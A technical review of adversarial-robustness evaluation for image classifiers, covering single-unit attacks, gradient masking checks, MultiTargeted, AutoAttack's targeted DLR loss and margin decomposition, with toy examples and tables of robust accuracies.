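The last column assumes that PGD never turns a wrong prediction into a right one. The first version probably took its PGD figures from the library's published results rather than from the runs the paper describes. Its L2 figure matches the library's 100-step result, but its L∞ figure matches the 20-step result. The library's 100-step L∞ result would have given 66.6%, and adding 20 restarts could only have raised it.

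These figures also include the model's ordinary mistakes as successes for PGD. The L2-trained model gets 42.1% of clean images wrong, so an attack that did nothing would score 42.1%, compared with zero for a unit attack under the changed-label rule in Suri's code. Because the scoring rules differ, a unit attack's 48% and PGD's 65% are weak evidence of which attack is stronger.

The row for the L2-trained ImageNet model has another problem. Its success rate falls from 48.1% with four units to 46.0% with eight. This can't happen if the eight units include the original four and the results come from the same run, because any image on which one of the four attacks succeeds also counts as a success for the eight. The released code meets both conditions, since it attacks all the chosen units once, then counts successes among the first one, the first four, the first eight and the full set.

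The two numbers must therefore come from different runs or different images, unless one is a typing error. Random variation could explain the drop if Suri and Evans used separate samples of about 1,000 images, since the difference between two such samples has a standard error of about 2.2 points. It is very unlikely to explain the drop if they used the full ImageNet validation set of 50,000 images, where 2.1 points means about 1,050 fewer successes. The drop doesn't affect the CIFAR-10 results directly, but it is a reason not to give much weight to differences of two or three points anywhere in the table.

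### Training a model to have less sensitive units

If small changes to single units can cause errors, making those units less sensitive might make the model more robust. Suri and Evans tested this with a regulariser, a penalty added to the usual cross-entropy loss. Training this way needs no attacked images, so it is much faster than adversarial training.

The penalty has two terms. For each of the 45 pairs of classes, the weight term in Suri's code finds the 16 features whose last-layer weights differ most between the two classes and averages those differences. It then keeps the largest average. These differences are the denominators in the formula for the Δ-value, so shrinking them makes the Δ-values larger if the margins stay the same.

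The reliance term looks at how much each feature contributes to the true class's lead over another class c on a particular image:

|h_i (W_yi − W_ci)| / Σ_j h_j

For each class, the code averages the 16 largest contributions, then averages the results over classes and images. This discourages the model from depending on a few strong features. If one feature supplies most of the true class's lead, an attacker can erase that lead by pushing the feature to zero. By default, the code multiplies the weight term by 10 and the reliance term by 100 before adding them to the cross-entropy.

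Larger Δ-values don't guarantee a more robust model, because neither penalty term refers to pixels. Suppose we double all of a model's last-layer features and halve all the weights that connect them to the logits. Both penalty terms halve and every Δ-value doubles, but the logits stay the same for every image, so the model is exactly as easy to fool as before. A unit that had to change by 4 now has to change by 8, and the same pixel changes that used to move it by 4 now move it by 8.

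The defence seems to work well against PGD. With an L2 budget, PGD fools the sensitivity-trained model on 40.8% of images, compared with 97.8% for the standard model. With an L∞ budget, it fools the sensitivity-trained model on 49.5%, which also looks good for a model that never saw an attacked image in training. Based on these results, Suri and Evans compare the defence favourably with L∞ adversarial training.

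Against the sensitivity-trained model, the sixteen-unit attack succeeds on 66.9% of images under L∞, 17.4 points more than PGD, and on 45.5% under L2, 4.7 points more. The stronger attack gives the better estimate of robust accuracy, which under L∞ is 33.1% rather than the 50.5% measured with PGD. When each model is judged by the strongest attack on it, the sensitivity-trained model is less robust than the L∞ adversarially trained one, which reverses the paper's comparison.

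The counting rules can't explain the gap if the PGD column counts every error. Any image whose label the unit attack changes was misclassified either before the attack or after it, so it is an error either way. The rules could explain the gap only if the PGD column leaves out images that the model already got wrong and the unit column includes them. Moving an image from one wrong label to another would then count as a success for the unit attack. If about one image in twenty were such a case, that would be enough to produce the L2 gap, but the L∞ gap would require more than one in six, so the L∞ result is more convincing.

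The training procedure may also have favoured a model that is hard to attack with PGD. Suri's script measures robustness during training with 20-step L2 PGD without restarts, and it appears to use the result to choose which version of the model to save. If PGD happened to work poorly against one version for reasons unrelated to real robustness, Suri and Evans would have been more likely to evaluate that version.

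### Did the defence mask its gradients?

A model has masked gradients when adversarial examples exist within the budget but its gradients don't lead an attack to them. Such a model looks robust to PGD but is still easy to fool. Gradient masking could explain the sensitivity-trained model's results, though the published evidence doesn't establish that it does.

Similar defences have failed this way before. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) examined two logit penalties that take little compute, Clean Logit Pairing and Logit Squeezing. Both made adversarial examples harder for gradient methods to find without making the model more robust. A model's apparent robustness also depended heavily on the settings of PGD. *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tested logit penalties on CIFAR-10 models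 without adversarial training, and a targeted version of Auto-PGD with five restarts reduced the models' robust accuracy to zero. The penalties did help when the models also had adversarial training.

Suri and Evans's regulariser is related to these penalties. The signed feature contributions in its reliance term, before division by total feature size, sum to the logit difference between the true class and its rival, apart from the constants. Because of the division, the penalty doesn't limit the logits directly. If every feature doubles and the weights stay the same, the logits roughly double but both penalty terms are unchanged. Larger logits lower the cross-entropy on images the model already classifies correctly, so training encourages this scaling.

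Very large logit differences would shrink the cross-entropy gradient that PGD follows, but an attack on one hidden unit doesn't use that gradient for its search direction. This is one way the defence could hamper PGD more than the unit attack, but it is only a hypothesis until someone measures the model's logits. Another easy test would be to run PGD on the margin loss, which doesn't have this problem.

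Comparing the two attacks narrows down where any gradient masking could be. Both send gradients back through the same layers between the features and the pixels, so if those layers gave useless gradients, the unit attack should struggle too. Its success suggests that the problem lies in how PGD's loss combines the features, or in how PGD searches. Conflicting gradients from different logits could also cause the problem, even without any masking.

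The unit attack may also do better simply because it tries sixteen directions. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) studied models with label smoothing, which trains a classifier to be less than fully certain of the right answer. Ordinary PGD made these models look robust, but three attacks that try more directions almost destroyed the defence. Varying the starting point helped most, followed by taking larger steps and then aiming at different rival classes. Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss made no critical difference.

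PGD in Suri and Evans's experiment already had 20 restarts, more than the number of units, which weakens this explanation. But random starting points may all lead PGD towards the same few rival classes, whereas each unit gives the attack a different objective. To separate the two effects, one could attack sixteen random units, or give PGD sixteen objectives that each depend on all the logits.

Recent defences can still look much stronger or weaker depending on the loss that the evaluator picks. *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) presents a method called ConjMask that strongly resists standard gradient attacks without adversarial training, but accuracy falls nearly to zero when the attack replaces cross-entropy with a rescaled margin loss. Adding a logit penalty and a consistency penalty raises accuracy under this attack from 0.20% to 28.36% for the EfficientNet-B0 architecture, but only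 from 13.96% to 15.91% for ViT-Tiny. The penalties also lower accuracy under cross-entropy attacks for both architectures.

#### Tests that could settle it

Suri and Evans don't report the usual checks for masked gradients. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) applies three of them to its own defence. Masking is likely if a larger budget doesn't lower robust accuracy, if a one-step attack succeeds more often than a multi-step one, or if the defence relies on randomness in the gradients. The first two checks would be easy to run on the sensitivity-trained VGG-19.

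An extreme version of the budget check lets the attacker change every pixel to any value. Robust accuracy should then be zero, since the attacker can replace the whole image. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers that read ballots, reports that one ResNet-20 still kept 16% accuracy under an unlimited attack with momentum, a variant of PGD that carries over part of each previous step. Gradient masking affected all the iterative attacks on this architecture when they used cross-entropy.

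Another check for masked gradients uses an attack that doesn't need the model's gradients. It estimates slopes by making small random changes to the input and measuring how the output changes. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) runs one such attack, SPSA, on several kinds of classifier. PGD was stronger on all but one, the Laplace RFC, where SPSA's success indicated masked gradients. Passing this check is weaker evidence than failing it, because SPSA used only 16 samples for most of its slope estimates. Noise in those estimates could make SPSA do worse than PGD even on a model with masked gradients.

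The sixteen-unit attack is also a useful check on PGD. Whatever the cause, its L∞ result is strong evidence that PGD missed adversarial examples that another attack could find.

### Later evidence on single units

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published an independent replication of Suri and Evans's table or a test of the k-unit attack on newer defended models. The closest recent work is by Nakka and Alahi, but they attack middle-layer channels to fool other models, so their results can't confirm these success rates.

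*Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022) uses PGD to measure how far an attacker can move individual last-layer features of ResNet-50 models. It compares these features with neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects. The search is thorough, with 250 steps at twice the permitted budget followed by a search within the budget, and the step size shrinks whenever progress stops. But the study doesn't measure whether the predicted label changes. Combining its measurements with Δ-values would show how often an attacker can cause an error by moving a single unit, which Suri and Evans's paper doesn't report.

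*SteerTrace* (2026) starts from a successful full attack and traces its effect to particular hidden units. It studies six world-action models, which predict both what a robot will see and what it should do. Restoring 1,024 hidden units to their clean values, just 0.36% of those in the layers examined, removes 72–96% of the attack's targeted effect. Restoring the same number of random units removes at most 4%. Choosing the units that the attack changed most is also much less effective than choosing those with the greatest estimated influence on the outcome.

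The important units depend on the attack as well as the model. In two of the six models, restoring the units that mattered for a different attack removed only 16–35% of the effect, compared with 91–107% for the units that mattered for the attack itself. This supports the idea that a small share of units can account for most of an attack's effect, but that share was 1,024 units acting together, which is far from a single-unit attack.

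## When does attacking one rival class at a time beat PGD on the full loss?

A logit difference is a more reliable target than a hidden unit, because pushing it far enough always changes the label. Gowal and colleagues used this fact to build MultiTargeted, an attack that runs PGD against one rival class at a time. It tends to beat PGD on a full loss when the model is almost linear within the perturbation budget and the attack can reach only a few rival classes. Many adversarially trained image classifiers meet both conditions, and attacks of this kind are now part of the standard robustness test.

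### How MultiTargeted works

Ordinary PGD climbs the same loss at every restart. MultiTargeted picks a new rival class t at each restart and climbs

z_t − z_y

until it has worked through the whole list of rivals. It then starts the list again if any restarts are left. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 180 restarts gives each of the nine rivals 20 runs. Everything else is as in PGD, and any wrong label still counts as a success, so the chosen class only steers the search.

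Gowal and colleagues replaced the usual sign steps with Adam, an optimiser that adapts each pixel's step size to that pixel's recent gradients. The step size started at 0.1, then dropped to 0.01 halfway through a run and to 0.001 after three quarters. They used these settings for every model but tuned ordinary PGD separately for each one by searching over optimisers, step sizes and losses, so any bias from this tuning would favour PGD.

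### A three-class example

A model with a single input number x and three classes is enough to show how a full loss can lead PGD the wrong way. Its logits are

z_0 = 2, z_1 = 1 + x, z_2 = −2.6x

The true class is 0, the clean input is x = 0, and the attacker may change x by up to 0.8.

| x | z_0 (true) | z_1 | z_2 | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 2 | 0.2 | 2.08 | 2 (wrong) |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
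| 0.8 | 2 | 1.8 | −2.08 | 0 |

The only adversarial examples are to the left of x = −0.77. But PGD on the margin loss starts by moving right, because class 1 is the strongest rival at x = 0 and the loss there, z_1 − z_0, has a slope of +1. The run ends at x = 0.8, where z_1 is still 0.2 below z_0.

PGD on cross-entropy fails here even though the loss includes class 2. At the clean logits (2, 1, 0), the weights on the two rivals are 0.245 and 0.090, as calculated earlier, so the slope is 0.245 × 1 − 0.090 × 2.6, or about +0.011. The slope is almost zero, but PGD with sign steps uses only its sign, so it takes a full step to the right.

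A run aimed at class 2 maximizes z_2 − z_0 = −2.6x − 2. The slope is −2.6 everywhere, so the run moves left to x = −0.8, and the label flips.

Both full losses are correctly higher at the left end than at the right. Cross-entropy is about 0.81 at the left and 0.61 at the right, and the margin loss is 0.08 and −0.2. The loss is highest in the right place, but PGD climbs toward a lower local maximum. This differs from Robey and colleagues' example, where cross-entropy was higher for the wrong candidate.

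Random starts help PGD because a run that begins far enough to the left will go left. For the margin loss, the dividing point is x = −0.278, where the rivals tie, and about 33% of uniformly random starts lie to the left of it. For cross-entropy, the dividing point is the loss's minimum at x = −0.012, so about 49% of runs succeed. Two restarts raise these figures to 55% and 74%. PGD on the margin loss would need 12 restarts for a 99% chance of success, whereas MultiTargeted always succeeds with two, one for each rival.

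### The theorem

Gowal and colleagues prove that this advantage holds for any model that is linear throughout a convex set of permitted inputs. For such a model with C classes, MultiTargeted finds an optimal attack within C − 1 restarts. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points, as the usual L∞ and L2 budgets do.

The proof rests on the fact that each logit difference in a linear model has the same gradient everywhere. Such a function has no lesser peaks on a convex set, so a run with enough steps reaches its highest value from any starting point. The highest possible margin loss is then just the best result over all the rivals:

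max_x max_t (z_t − z_y) = max_t max_x (z_t − z_y)

Ordinary PGD maximizes the largest margin over all rival classes, and the rival with the largest margin can change as x moves. In a linear model, this maximum is a convex function of x, so gradient ascent may climb toward a lower maximum, depending on where it starts. Cross-entropy is also convex in a linear model, so it has the same problem.

The theorem is stated for both cross-entropy and the margin loss, but the argument holds only for the margin loss. An input that raises two rival logits together can have a higher cross-entropy than one that raises a single rival logit as far as possible. This doesn't affect whether an attack can cause an error, because that depends only on the margin loss.

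Gowal and colleagues tested how often ordinary PGD fails on a million random linear models, with weights and constants between −1 and 1, a clean input of zero and a budget of 1. With three classes and two restarts, PGD fooled 96.16% of the classifiers that could be fooled. MultiTargeted fooled all of them, as the theorem guarantees.

PGD succeeded on 92.39% of the classifiers with only one reachable rival and on all of those where both rivals were reachable. With a single input number, it can't fail when both are reachable, because either there is an error at each end of the range or both rivals gain in the same direction and every run goes that way. Together with PGD's overall success rate, the 92.39% figure implies that about half of the attackable classifiers had just one reachable rival.

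In experiments with more classes, PGD also succeeded less often as the number of reachable rivals fell. A robust model leaves few rivals within reach, so PGD on the full loss is least reliable on the models whose robustness researchers most want to measure.

### Where the guarantee ends

Deep networks aren't linear, so a logit difference can have several peaks. The table below gives each rival's lead over the true class in an invented model that is piecewise linear, like a ReLU network. Values between the rows follow straight lines.

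| x | Lead of class 1 | Lead of class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | −1.8 | −0.7 |
| 0 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| 0.4 | −0.6 | −1.9 |
| 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| 0.8 | −0.6 | +1.3 |

From x = 0, and with small steps, PGD on the margin loss moves right because class 1 is ahead of class 2 and gaining in that direction. Near x = 0.59, class 2 overtakes class 1, so the loss switches to class 2 and PGD continues to an error at x = 0.8. PGD finds this error because of the switch between classes, which hurt it in the linear example. MultiTargeted fails from the same start because its run against class 1 stops at that class's peak at x = 0.6, and its run against class 2 goes left, where class 2 never catches up with the correct class.

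More restarts per class would solve the problem, since a run against class 2 succeeds if it starts to the right of 0.4. But only 25% of random starts fall there, whereas about 66% succeed with the margin loss. An attacker with a fixed number of runs may therefore do better on a strongly curved model by using one full loss for all of them.

Gowal and colleagues themselves give counterexamples in which the model is linear but the set of permitted inputs isn't convex. In these, shifting the clean input slightly changes which attack is more likely to succeed. They give no general rule for such cases, so it takes experiments to find out whether MultiTargeted beats PGD on real networks.

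### Results at equal budgets

The main comparison gives both attacks the same number of runs per image, with 1,000 steps in each run. It includes a CIFAR-10 model trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, and a model for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. These are the robust accuracies:

| Model | L∞ budget | Runs per image | PGD | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 180 | 44.51% | 44.05% |
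| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 180 | 53.70% | 53.07% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 0.3 | 1,800 | 88.21% | 88.43% |

On a test set of 10,000 images, MultiTargeted succeeds on 46 more images than PGD against the first model and 63 more against the second. On MNIST, PGD succeeds on 22 more. The differences are small, but more computation doesn't seem to close PGD's gap on CIFAR-10. PGD's results stopped improving as Gowal and colleagues added restarts, and MultiTargeted with one restart per class did better than PGD with hundreds. For some images, the region from which a full-loss run succeeds is probably so small that random starts almost never land in it.

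The attack doesn't always need to target every rival class. On three of four CIFAR-10 models, runs against only the two highest-scoring rivals clearly beat PGD with the same amount of computation. The exception was Mądry and colleagues' model.

On CIFAR-10, PGD also fooled the model on few images that the class-by-class MultiTargeted runs missed. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' model is 44.03% if one counts every image fooled by PGD, by MultiTargeted or by a mixture that alternates between them. MultiTargeted alone fools all but at most two of those images.

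#### ImageNet

The ImageNet comparison covers three networks trained against attacks that aimed at random classes, with a large L∞ budget of 16/255. Each run had 200 steps, and MultiTargeted made 20 runs against each rival class on its list. It beat PGD on all three networks once the list included two of the 999 rivals.

It also changed how a standard ResNet-152 compares with a version that adds "denoise" blocks, which are meant to suppress the effects of an attack inside the network. The denoise version looks more robust under PGD, but the two are about equally robust under MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues suggest that the denoise model has fewer reachable rivals, which would make it harder for PGD to attack, as with the random linear classifiers. They don't count the reachable rivals, so this explanation is plausible but untested. They also note that the result needn't contradict the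 original claims for the denoise blocks, which concerned attacks aimed at random classes.

#### Testing for linearity

If linearity makes class-by-class attacks work, the MNIST model should be less linear than the CIFAR-10 models. Gowal and colleagues tested this by measuring how much a logit's gradient varies within the budget. They took a hundred random inputs around a test image, computed the gradient of a logit at each one and stacked these gradients into a matrix. They computed the matrix's singular values, which measure how much the gradients extend in each independent direction. A linear logit has the same gradient everywhere, so only one singular value is above zero. The faster the values fall off, the closer the model is to linear.

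The test isn't perfect, because gradients that all lie along one line but differ in length or reverse direction would also give a single non-zero value. A logit with such gradients could still have several peaks.

The results fit the theory all the same. The singular values fell off faster for the CIFAR-10 models than for the MNIST models. Among three adversarially trained MNIST models, a small network was the most linear, and it was the only one on which MultiTargeted beat PGD with the same number of steps:

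| MNIST model | PGD, 180 runs | MultiTargeted, 180 runs | MultiTargeted, 1,620 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 88.49% | 88.89% | 88.45% |
| Gowal and colleagues, similar size | 91.98% | 92.96% | 92.05% |
| Gowal and colleagues, small | 74.13% | 73.56% | 73.11% |

With nine times as many runs, MultiTargeted roughly matched PGD on the two larger networks. We would expect this if each logit difference has several peaks on those networks, so that maximizing it takes many starting points. However, the comparison covers only three MNIST models, and the small one is also much less robust, so linearity may not be the only relevant difference.

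### How AutoAttack made class-by-class attacks standard

MultiTargeted appeared in 2019, and AutoAttack made the idea routine a year later. Croce and Hein wanted a test that needs no tuning, since many authors had overestimated their own defences by using badly tuned attacks. AutoAttack runs four attacks:

- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, with one run of 100 steps
- Auto-PGD on a targeted loss, with 100 steps against each of nine rival classes
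- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, also against nine rival classes
- Square Attack, a black-box attack that tries up to 5,000 random changes without using gradients

Two of the four attacks therefore target one class at a time. According to the *RobustBench* paper, each attack runs only on the images on which the earlier ones failed.

Auto-PGD removes the need to choose a step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss hasn't improved since. After each halving it returns to the best point so far. Each step also keeps some of the previous step's movement.

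#### The DLR loss

The targeted runs use a version of the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

DLR = −(z_y − max_{c≠y} z_c) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

Here z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest logits. The numerator is the margin, and the denominator cancels the scale of the logits. If the first class is true, the loss is −1/2 for the logits (2, 1, 0) and still −1/2 for (20, 10, 0), where the cross-entropy weights had shrunk to 0.000045. Scaling up a model's logits therefore doesn't weaken the gradient of this loss.

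To aim at a class t, Croce and Hein replace the strongest rival with t and change the denominator:

targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2)

If t were the third-ranked class and the true class were still on top, the original denominator would equal the numerator, so the loss would stay at −1 and its gradient would be zero. The new denominator brings in two more logits, so this attack is slightly less purely single-target than MultiTargeted, but the sign of the loss still depends only on whether t is ahead of the true class.

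#### Why nine targets?

Croce and Hein chose the targeted version of Auto-PGD after comparing it with an untargeted version on the DLR loss. The targeted attack was stronger on 35 of the 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The improvement was often between one and four points, but on one CIFAR-10 model robust accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted attack and 35.93% under the targeted one. The exception was a defence that makes the classifier discontinuous, and therefore far from locally linear. On MNIST, the untargeted version was stronger on six of nine models and tied on one, in line with Gowal and colleagues' results.

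The targeted attack had a larger budget, with up to 900 steps per image across nine targets, while the untargeted attack had up to 500 across five restarts. The extra steps probably explain part of the improvement. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, the gap was 1.75 points here and 0.46 in Gowal and colleagues' equal-budget comparison, though their comparison also used far longer runs.

The targeted runs are also the most dependable part of AutoAttack. On all 49 models tested, they brought robust accuracy to within 12 points of what the strongest of the four attacks achieved. In its worst case, Auto-PGD on cross-entropy left a model with an accuracy of 89.48%, which the targeted runs reduced to zero. AutoAttack as a whole gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one of the 49 models, and for 13 of them it was lower by more than 10 points.

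Part of the benefit comes from committing to one class, apart from any gain from trying many. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (2025) studies models trained with a high softmax temperature, a constant that divides the logits before they become probabilities. These models strongly resist untargeted PGD but not targeted attacks. The paper attributes this to cross-entropy pulling the input towards all the wrong classes at once, which a targeted loss doesn't have to do. It also argues that untargeted DLR is in effect a targeted attack on whichever rival class is strongest. On that view, Croce and Hein compared attacking the strongest rival with attacking nine fixed targets.

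AutoAttack's targeted attacks try nine rival classes, which covers every rival on CIFAR-10 but leaves out 990 on ImageNet. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) shows ImageNet images on which AutoAttack fails because the vulnerable class isn't among the nine.

### What evaluators use in 2025 and 2026

RobustBench still uses AutoAttack as its standard test, but it also invites attacks designed for a particular defence and records the lowest accuracy found. MultiTargeted supplied some of these records. For the three models at the top of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard in the *RobustBench* paper, adding MultiTargeted to AutoAttack lowered accuracy from 66.58% to 66.56%, from 65.88% to 65.87% and from 64.64% to 64.58%. This is at most six more errors in 10,000 images, so once an evaluation includes nine targeted runs, more runs of the same kind add little.

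The benchmark excludes classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, those with random components and those that solve an optimisation problem for each input, because standard attacks can fail on these models even when they aren't robust. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 models, published between 2018 and 2024, on the benchmark's main CIFAR-10 leaderboard.

On leading models, PGD with cross-entropy still overstates robustness. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, tested RobustBench's top ten CIFAR-10 models. PGD with 100 steps on cross-entropy gave robust accuracies between 2.2 and 6.9 percentage points higher than AutoAttack did. AutoAttack uses many more steps, so this isn't a fair comparison of the losses.

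Xie and colleagues also designed a stronger single attack, the Probability Margin Attack (PMA). It first attacks one class's probability, then the difference between the strongest rival's probability and the true class's. PMA came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on all 29 models they tested, so a better-designed attack can recover most of what PGD misses without going through the rivals one by one. But adding a second attack still helped. Of the 16 they tried adding to PMA, nine-target Auto-PGD, which attacks class by class, lowered robust accuracy the most on each of the ten CIFAR-10 models, by 0.05 to 0.52 points. Together, the two attacks were slightly stronger than AutoAttack on all 29 models.

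The best evidence against relying on targeted runs comes from Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*. They let an algorithm assemble its own bundle of attacks by repeatedly buying whatever gave the largest improvement per forward or backward pass. For most attacks, the algorithm could choose between random restarts and runs aimed at the nine highest-scoring rivals. With 12,000 passes to spend, it divided them like this:

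| Norm | Basic runs | Random restarts | Targeted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 3,200 | 8,700 | 100 |
| L2 | 3,300 | 4,000 | 4,700 |

Under L∞, the norm for which Gowal and colleagues reported their results, the algorithm used less than 1% of its passes for targeted runs. Under L2, it used more passes for targeted runs than for restarts, but only with the full 12,000 passes. With 8,000, it used 3,000 for restarts and 2,200 for targeted runs. With 4,000, it made no targeted runs under either norm.

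This doesn't refute the earlier results, because Scionis and colleagues had a different goal. Their attacks look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, and the algorithm scored them over a range of budgets instead of at one ε. At the standard L∞ budget, AutoAttack still led by an average of 0.2 points on 13 models that the algorithm hadn't used, while the new bundle led by 1.5 points under L2. AutoAttack's lead under L∞ may come from its targeted runs or from Square Attack, which had no equivalent in the new bundle. Running AutoAttack with nine restarts instead of nine targets would test more directly whether targeting helps.

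Recent papers apply AutoAttack in different ways. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs all four attacks on 1,024 images. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) reports AutoAttack alongside PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack. Others run a reduced version to save computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* leaves out FAB, one of the two class-by-class attacks, uses shorter runs, and tests only a quarter of the CIFAR images. These changes give accuracies about half a point above those on the leaderboard.

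Some evaluations still don't use AutoAttack. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (November 2026) uses PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack and FGSM, which takes a single gradient step. It tests many perturbation budgets, which shows how accuracy declines as attacks get larger. But if its models resemble those Xie and colleagues tested, its PGD accuracies could be several points too high.

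## Why can pushing one logit succeed where the full loss fails?

Targeting one wrong class at a time avoids conflict between the gradients for different wrong classes, but the gradient that raises the target's logit can still conflict with the one that lowers the true class's logit. Ma and colleagues call this "imbalanced gradients" when one of the two dominates and sends the attack in a poor direction. Dropping the dominant term makes PGD much stronger on a few defended models, but dropping either term makes it weaker on an ordinary adversarially trained model.

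### A wrong turn with only one rival

Ma and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier that has one input number and two classes. The true class is 1, the clean input is x = 0, and the attacker may change x by up to 2. These numbers are invented but follow the same pattern, with straight lines between the rows:

| x | z_1 (true) | z_2 (rival) | Margin loss | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
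| −2 | 4.0 | 4.5 | +0.5 | 2 (wrong) |
| −1 | 4.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 | 1 |
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 1 |

Near x = 0, moving right by 1 lowers the true logit by 1 and the rival logit, z_2, by only 0.5. The margin loss therefore increases to the right, and PGD moves to x = 2, where the classifier is still correct. An attack that only lowers the true logit also ends there. An attack that only raises z_2 moves left and reaches x = −2, where the classifier is wrong even though the true logit is higher than at the start.

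In the earlier three-class example, PGD failed because it moved toward the wrong rival class. Here there is only one rival, so MultiTargeted would maximize the margin loss itself and also fail from x = 0. Cross-entropy fails too, because with two classes it rises and falls with the margin loss. A random start helps only if it is below −1, which is a quarter of the range.

The single-logit attack's success also depended on luck. If the true logit had reached 5 at x = −2, the attack would have maximized z_2 and still failed.

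### Measuring the imbalance

An image has thousands of input values, and the two terms can conflict at any of them. Ma and colleagues summarise the conflict in a gradient imbalance ratio. They take only the input values where the two gradients have opposite signs and sort them by which gradient is larger. They then add up the sizes of the margin loss's gradient in each group. If r_1 is the total where the rival term is larger and r_2 the total where the true-class term is larger, the ratio is

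GIR = max(r_1/r_2, r_2/r_1)

Take four pixels:

| Pixel | Gradient of z_max | Gradient of −z_y | Sum | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −4 | −3 | r_2 |
| B | +3 | −2 | +1 | r_1 |
| C | +2 | +1 | +3 | neither |
| D | −1 | +4 | +3 | r_2 |

Here z_max is the highest wrong-class logit. The totals are r_1 = 1 and r_2 = 6, so the ratio is 6.

Averaged over 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, some defended models had far higher ratios than a normally trained model or one that used Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training. But a high ratio doesn't prove that an attack will fail, and Ma and colleagues warn that it can't fully account for success rates. The ratio also doesn't measure the amount of conflict. If two terms opposed each other at every pixel, and each was larger at half the pixels by similar amounts, the ratio would be near 1.

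### Testing each term separately

A more direct test is to run the same attack on each term separately. Ma and colleagues ran 20-step PGD on all the CIFAR-10 test images with four objectives: cross-entropy, the margin loss, the top rival's logit alone, and the true class's logit alone, pushed down. All four attacks used a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255.

On Mądry and colleagues' model, both single-logit attacks were weaker than the margin loss, as expected, since each ignores half the information that loss uses. On four other defended models, raising the top rival's logit alone fooled the classifier more often than the margin loss did. These models were trained with variants of adversarial training called Sense, FeaScatter, Bilateral and Adv-Interp.

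Cross-entropy did about as well on those four models as pushing down the true logit, which suggests that the true-class term dominates cross-entropy too. This may be because the true class's weight in the cross-entropy gradient is as large as the nine rivals' weights combined. If the rivals have similar probabilities, each gets only about a ninth of that combined weight, and their gradients can partly cancel.

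On Adv-Interp, Ma and colleagues also moved an image in the direction that lowers the true logit and found that the margin loss stayed almost flat, but it rose steeply when they moved the image in the opposite direction. As in the toy example, the attack could succeed by letting the true logit increase.

On undefended models, where there is no such problem to avoid, attacking a single logit can be slower than using the full loss. In *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020) attacked a normally trained ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images, each time aiming for a chosen wrong label. With the total pixel change per step held equal, cross-entropy reached the label in 55 steps on average, while the target logit alone took 80. Early in the attack, cross-entropy both lowers the original class and raises the target, while the single-logit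 loss only raises the target. A loss on two logits took 95 steps but needed a smaller total perturbation than the single logit. Nearly all the attacks eventually succeeded, so the experiment compares speed rather than success rates, and the number of steps varied widely between images.

### Margin decomposition

An attacker doesn't know beforehand which term to drop, and maximizing one logit doesn't guarantee an error. Ma and colleagues' margin decomposition attack handles both difficulties by attacking a single term first and the full margin loss afterwards. In the 2023 revision of their paper, a run has 100 steps:

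1. Start at a point within the budget and take 20 PGD steps on one term. This is the top rival's logit in one run and the negated true logit in the next.
2. From the point reached, take 80 steps on the full margin loss.
3. Keep the image with the highest margin loss found so far, then restart with the other term.

The step size starts at 2ε in the first stage and gradually shrinks to zero. The attack also has a class-by-class version, which replaces the highest-scoring wrong class with a different target class at each restart.

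The original 2020 paper gives the clearest comparison, because its runs all had 40 steps, except for those in AutoAttack. Decomposition split them evenly between the two stages. These are some of the robust accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Defence | PGD, 2 runs | Decomposition, 2 runs | MultiTargeted, 20 runs | Class-by-class decomposition, 20 runs | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 45.94% | 45.64% | 45.34% | 45.25% | 45.17% |
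| TRADES | 55.00% | 53.10% | 52.67% | 52.78% | 53.18% |
| MMA | 51.09% | 45.63% | 42.62% | 41.92% | 45.69% |
| Bilateral | 60.95% | 39.82% | 55.07% | 37.21% | 37.96% |
| Adv-Interp | 72.48% | 45.33% | 61.22% | 37.59% | 38.58% |
| FeaScatter | 68.64% | 43.12% | 43.10% | 36.86% | 38.79% |
| Sense | 59.86% | 40.64% | 46.22% | 35.25% | 36.10% |
| JARN-AT1 | 42.50% | 15.03% | 16.01% | 14.60% | 30.11% |

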